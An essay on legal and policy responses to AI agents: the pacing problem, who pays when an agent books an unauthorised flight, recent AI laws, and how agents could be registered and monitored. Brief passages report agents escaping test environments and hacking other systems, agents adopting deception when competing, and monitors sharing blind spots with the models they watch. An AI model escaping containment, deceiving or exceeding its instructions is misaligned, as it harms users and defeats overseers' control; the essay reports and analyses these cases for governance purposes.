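In *Social Change* (1922), the classic statement of this worry, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that a society's tools usually change first and its laws and customs adapt later. He called the period of poor fit in between "cultural lag." His main example was industrial accidents. By about 1870 American factories had machines that injured large numbers of workers, but states began passing workers' compensation laws only around 1910. Legal scholars now call this gap the "pacing problem," a name that Gary Marchant and colleagues helped spread in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011).

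One objection is that existing law can usually be applied to new technology. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the US judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that courts apply ordinary law to horse sales and injuries from horse kicks, and argued that the internet mostly needed no special law either. By the same reasoning, the law of contract, negligence and agency already covers an AI agent that buys the wrong ticket.

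Ogburn's example shows the weakness of this reply. Negligence law already covered factory accidents, but injured workers had to prove that the employer was at fault, and they could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if they had known the job was dangerous. Courts could decide every case, but for about 40 years their decisions left injured workers with much of the cost.

### How far agents move while a law takes effect

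If the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a delay of L months. The table uses METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months and its original one of seven months.

| Delay | Example | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's SB 53, from signing to taking effect | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12 months | New York's RAISE Act, from signing to taking effect | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
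| 18 months | Start-up period for most of the proposed SAFE AI Act | 32-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 24 months | EU AI Act, from entering into force to the start of enforcement against general-purpose models | 100-fold | 11-fold |

An 18-month start-up period covers five doublings at the faster rate, so Congress would have the same problem as a hospital that tests an agent for 18 months. Writing the law adds to these delays. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it.

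Some rules become outdated much faster than others. A list of dangerous abilities that companies must test for could be badly out of date after 18 months, but a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours works equally well whether an agent can do an hour's work or a year's. Rules about who pays for damage also keep working as agents improve, so the pacing problem is least serious for liability, provided the existing rules give sensible answers.

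### Who answers for a purchase nobody ordered

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a refundable flight to Lisbon for under €600. A travel company runs the agent on a model rented from an AI developer. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €900. The traveller didn't ask for this ticket, nobody at the travel company chose it, and the developer has had no contact with the traveller.

#### The user

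If an AI agent books the wrong flight, the airline will expect the traveller to pay, and the traveller probably has to. In the US, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The Act lets people cancel some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, but it is unclear whether this covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent. Shoppers in the EU can return most online purchases within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover plane tickets.

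In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange, Quoine, which then reversed the trades. The court ruled that the contracts stood. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program. This made sense because the program always did the same thing with the same inputs. This test would be much harder to apply to a language model, which chooses its own steps, partly at random, and whose developers could not have had the particular transaction in mind.

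The result might be different if the law treated an AI agent like a human agent. Suppose a human assistant had spent €900 without authority, and the traveller had done nothing to make the airline think the assistant had it. The traveller might not have to pay, and the airline could sue the assistant. An AI agent has no money, so under the same rule the airline would bear the loss. American agency law avoids this by treating computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the traveller bears the loss.

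#### The company that runs the agent

The traveller could then try to recover the money from the travel company. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The decision concerned a chatbot and doesn't bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for an agent.

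A California law, AB 316, has ruled out a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

For negligence, that means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

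B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. Suppose the agent buys a wrong ticket once in 1,000 bookings, at an average loss of €300. The expected loss is then €0.30 per booking. If the company could prevent these errors for €0.05 per booking with a screen that asks the traveller to confirm the price and refund terms, leaving it out is negligent. Checking everything the agent does would take €2 worth of the traveller's time, which is more than it would save, so on these numbers the travel company should pay for the loss.

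A court would need to estimate P, though, and only the travel company and the developer have the records to do so. The company's terms of service may also place the risk on the traveller, as far as consumer law allows.

#### The developer

The developer is the hardest to hold liable. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a family whose agent deleted its photographs might have a claim. But it excludes purely financial losses, such as the cost of the traveller's wrong ticket.

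The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This fits agents better than any of the rules above because it applies even if nobody ordered the action. It might still not help the traveller, who was using the agent and so may not be a third party. It would most clearly help outsiders, such as a company whose servers an agent broke into.

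One argument against holding users responsible only for what they explicitly requested is that it would give them a good reason to keep their instructions vague. In an experiment published in Nature in 2025, the share of people who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as low as 12% when they could give an AI a general goal, such as making more money, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). People who would not lie themselves were apparently willing to set a goal and let the AI lie for them.

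### What governments have done so far

Few of the main laws and proposals are about agents:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Commission can evaluate models, restrict sales and fine providers | Models in general |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Large developers' models |
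| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers' models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Large developers' models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions | Models in general; the liability rule suits agents |
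| Singapore's framework | Published January 2026, voluntary | Guidance for organisations that use agents | Agents |

Raji and Bashir found only one formal framework devoted to agents, Singapore's. There is also little research to inform such rules. Their search for peer-reviewed work on governing agents produced only 21 papers. They classed two as qualitative or empirical, and most of the others were conceptual.

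A law about models can also restrain agents, because a company that has to test a model before selling it will usually test what the model does with tools. But such a law applies to the developer. It may not reach a travel company that uses the model to run a booking agent, even though that company chose the tools, the spending limit and whether the agent asks for confirmation.

The EU has the strongest powers in force. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, exempts some research, and The Next Web reported in October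 that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests the agents escaped from. If they are right, the Act would not apply to some of the worst things agents have done so far.

American states have moved faster than the EU. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect three months later, according to ComplexDiscovery. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first fine would therefore be less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

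Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that states passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy shifted towards deregulation. ComplexDiscovery notes that a presidential order in December 2025 tried to curb state rules.

The November midterms may change this. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all voted for an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress, could win large majorities in both parties.

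#### International talks

Governments meet about AI frequently but make binding commitments much less often. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes about six weeks in mid-2026 that included a G7 summit with AI executives and a UN meeting of all 193 member states.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Axios reported that the US had announced a channel for AI incidents in September, which could be more useful for incidents involving agents. If an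 American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials would need to establish quickly that it wasn't an attack.

AI100, a Stanford study that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years, recently reviewed these efforts. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the conclusions of the panel's November report. AI governance is fragmented, and countries increasingly treat it as a matter of national security and agree on little about its direction. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the panel also found that international declarations have no legal force and that the US and China both see AI as a contest they must win. The panel thinks effective rules depend on those two countries cooperating, which makes the vagueness of the Shenzhen talks more worrying.

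The panel applied the pacing problem to its own report, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

### Institutions designed for agents

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called on governments and companies to start building institutions that can steer AI. Their statement was four sentences long (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*), so it left the design of those institutions to others.

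#### Identity and registration

If an agent buys the wrong ticket, a court can't make anyone pay for it without knowing whose agent it was. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that agents carry identifiers and that the companies running them keep logs of what they do. Törnberg would hold the person or organisation operating the agent responsible. Damaging the agent's own reputation is little punishment, because its operator can delete it and start a copy under another name.

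Moltbook, an open social network for agents, shows some of the difficulties of governing them. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook had over 770,000 registered agents, but only about 12% were active when researchers studied it. A leak also exposed 1.5 million of the digital keys agents use to identify themselves. A criminal with a stolen key could act under somebody else's registration, and the innocent operator would have to prove they weren't responsible.

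Registration also tends to miss the people it is most needed for, since someone running an agent to commit fraud won't register it. Honest users would lose some privacy, because an identifier attached to every errand would let companies or governments track them. Requiring identification only for actions such as payments and court filings would limit both problems. An unregistered agent could still read the news, but a bank would refuse to deal with it.

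#### Rules built into the systems agents use

The traveller's dispute would not have arisen if the agent's payment card had declined anything over €600. A limit like this takes effect immediately, needs no judge and works even if the agent has misunderstood the task. Törnberg's journal for research agents extends the idea to a whole institution and records every decision in a public log.

Spending limits are easy to program, but most laws are not. A landlord must give "reasonable" notice, and a family court must consider a child's best interests. Someone has to interpret such rules, and people need a way to challenge the interpretation. Törnberg recommends recording the reasons for decisions and allowing independent appeals, but warns that an appeal can repeat the original bias if it isn't truly independent. That would be likely if the same model were used for both the original decision and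 the appeal.

Agents may also look for ways around the rules. Ruan cites research in which deception became the dominant strategy when agents competed, and accepts that such agents would treat institutions as obstacles. Törnberg notes that a public record could help people hold agents to account, but could also help the agents coordinate without permission.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues for a different approach, in which developers design agents to refuse to break the law even when their users want them to. This could stop an agent from hacking a server that nobody had thought to protect, but it would not prevent the purchase of the €900 ticket, which is legal.

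#### How much to build in advance

Ruan wants a complete set of institutions for agents that meet on the open internet, where no single company is in charge. Existing frameworks, including Singapore's and the EU's, have provisions that assume one jurisdiction or a fixed human in charge. Ruan used a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list 64 functions that a society of agents would need, and judged that the network around OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, had at most 19% of them. The score depends heavily on the theory, and a missing court counts as much as a missing way to pass on culture.

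Ruan's case for acting early is more convincing, because agent networks are still simple and their behavior will be harder to change later. But as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), while a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to choose the right rules. Törnberg's trials of different publishing rules could supply some of that knowledge. A journal run by agents could carry them out easily, but a country can't easily run two versions of its criminal law to see which works better.

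#### Agents working for regulators

Most governments can't check the AI they rely on. According to Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, a UN scientific panel found in July 2026 that most of the world lacks the expertise to inspect these systems. The panel also found that without independent testing, assurance of their safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. Regulators could use agents to make up for some of the staff they lack.

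Suppose companies send a regulator a million records of agent activity a day, ten of which show a serious violation. Staff who can read 1,000 records a day, chosen at random, would find about one violation every 100 days. Suppose instead that an agent reads all the records first. It flags all ten violations, but also 1% of the harmless records, which is about 10,000 false alarms. If staff read 1,000 of the flagged records a day, they would find about one violation a day. That is 100 times as many as before, even though 99.9% of the records they read would be false alarms.

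The calculation assumes that the regulator's agent recognises every violation. That is unlikely if the agent uses the same model as the agents it monitors, because it would share their blind spots. A regulator that rents its agents from a company it supervises also has a conflict of interest.

### What public bodies would need to know first

Before a tax office or a welfare agency uses an agent, it needs evidence that the agent meets the standards of public work. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) drew on research in public administration to set criteria for useful tests. A benchmark's tasks should be realistic and meaningful, connect into a whole process, and either come from the public sector or be subject to the same legal demands. The benchmark should report cost and fairness to different groups, as well as how often the agent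 succeeds.

They then used a language model, with experts checking its accuracy, to compare 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with these criteria. No benchmark met all of them. The biggest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in what the benchmarks measured.

Testing the whole process matters because government systems often fail before or after the main decision. Rystrøm and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and to MIDAS, a system in Michigan that falsely accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Reviews often attribute such failures to too much focus on the decision itself and too little on the steps around it, such as gathering the evidence. An agent that only prepares a file for an official can cause the same problem. It chooses which documents to include and how to present them, and an official who sees only the summary may not know that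 the agent made these choices.

The result doesn't mean that agents are unfit for government. The criteria describe an ideal test, and the researchers deliberately ignored whether anyone could afford to build one. Several narrower benchmarks used together might also cover most of what one office needs. But no available score is enough for an official to choose an agent today, so the office would have to run its own trial on old cases, including ones it originally got wrong.

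Voters could press governments to do this work. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and the AI100 panel found that the public has had little say so far. A Financial Times article listed on Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) reports that the panel's members argue that deploying AI is a collective choice. But according to Infobae, one experiment the panel members cite found that people who hear that AI is replacing jobs take less part in politics. If that holds outside the experiment, pressure on governments could weaken just as agents start to affect more people's work.
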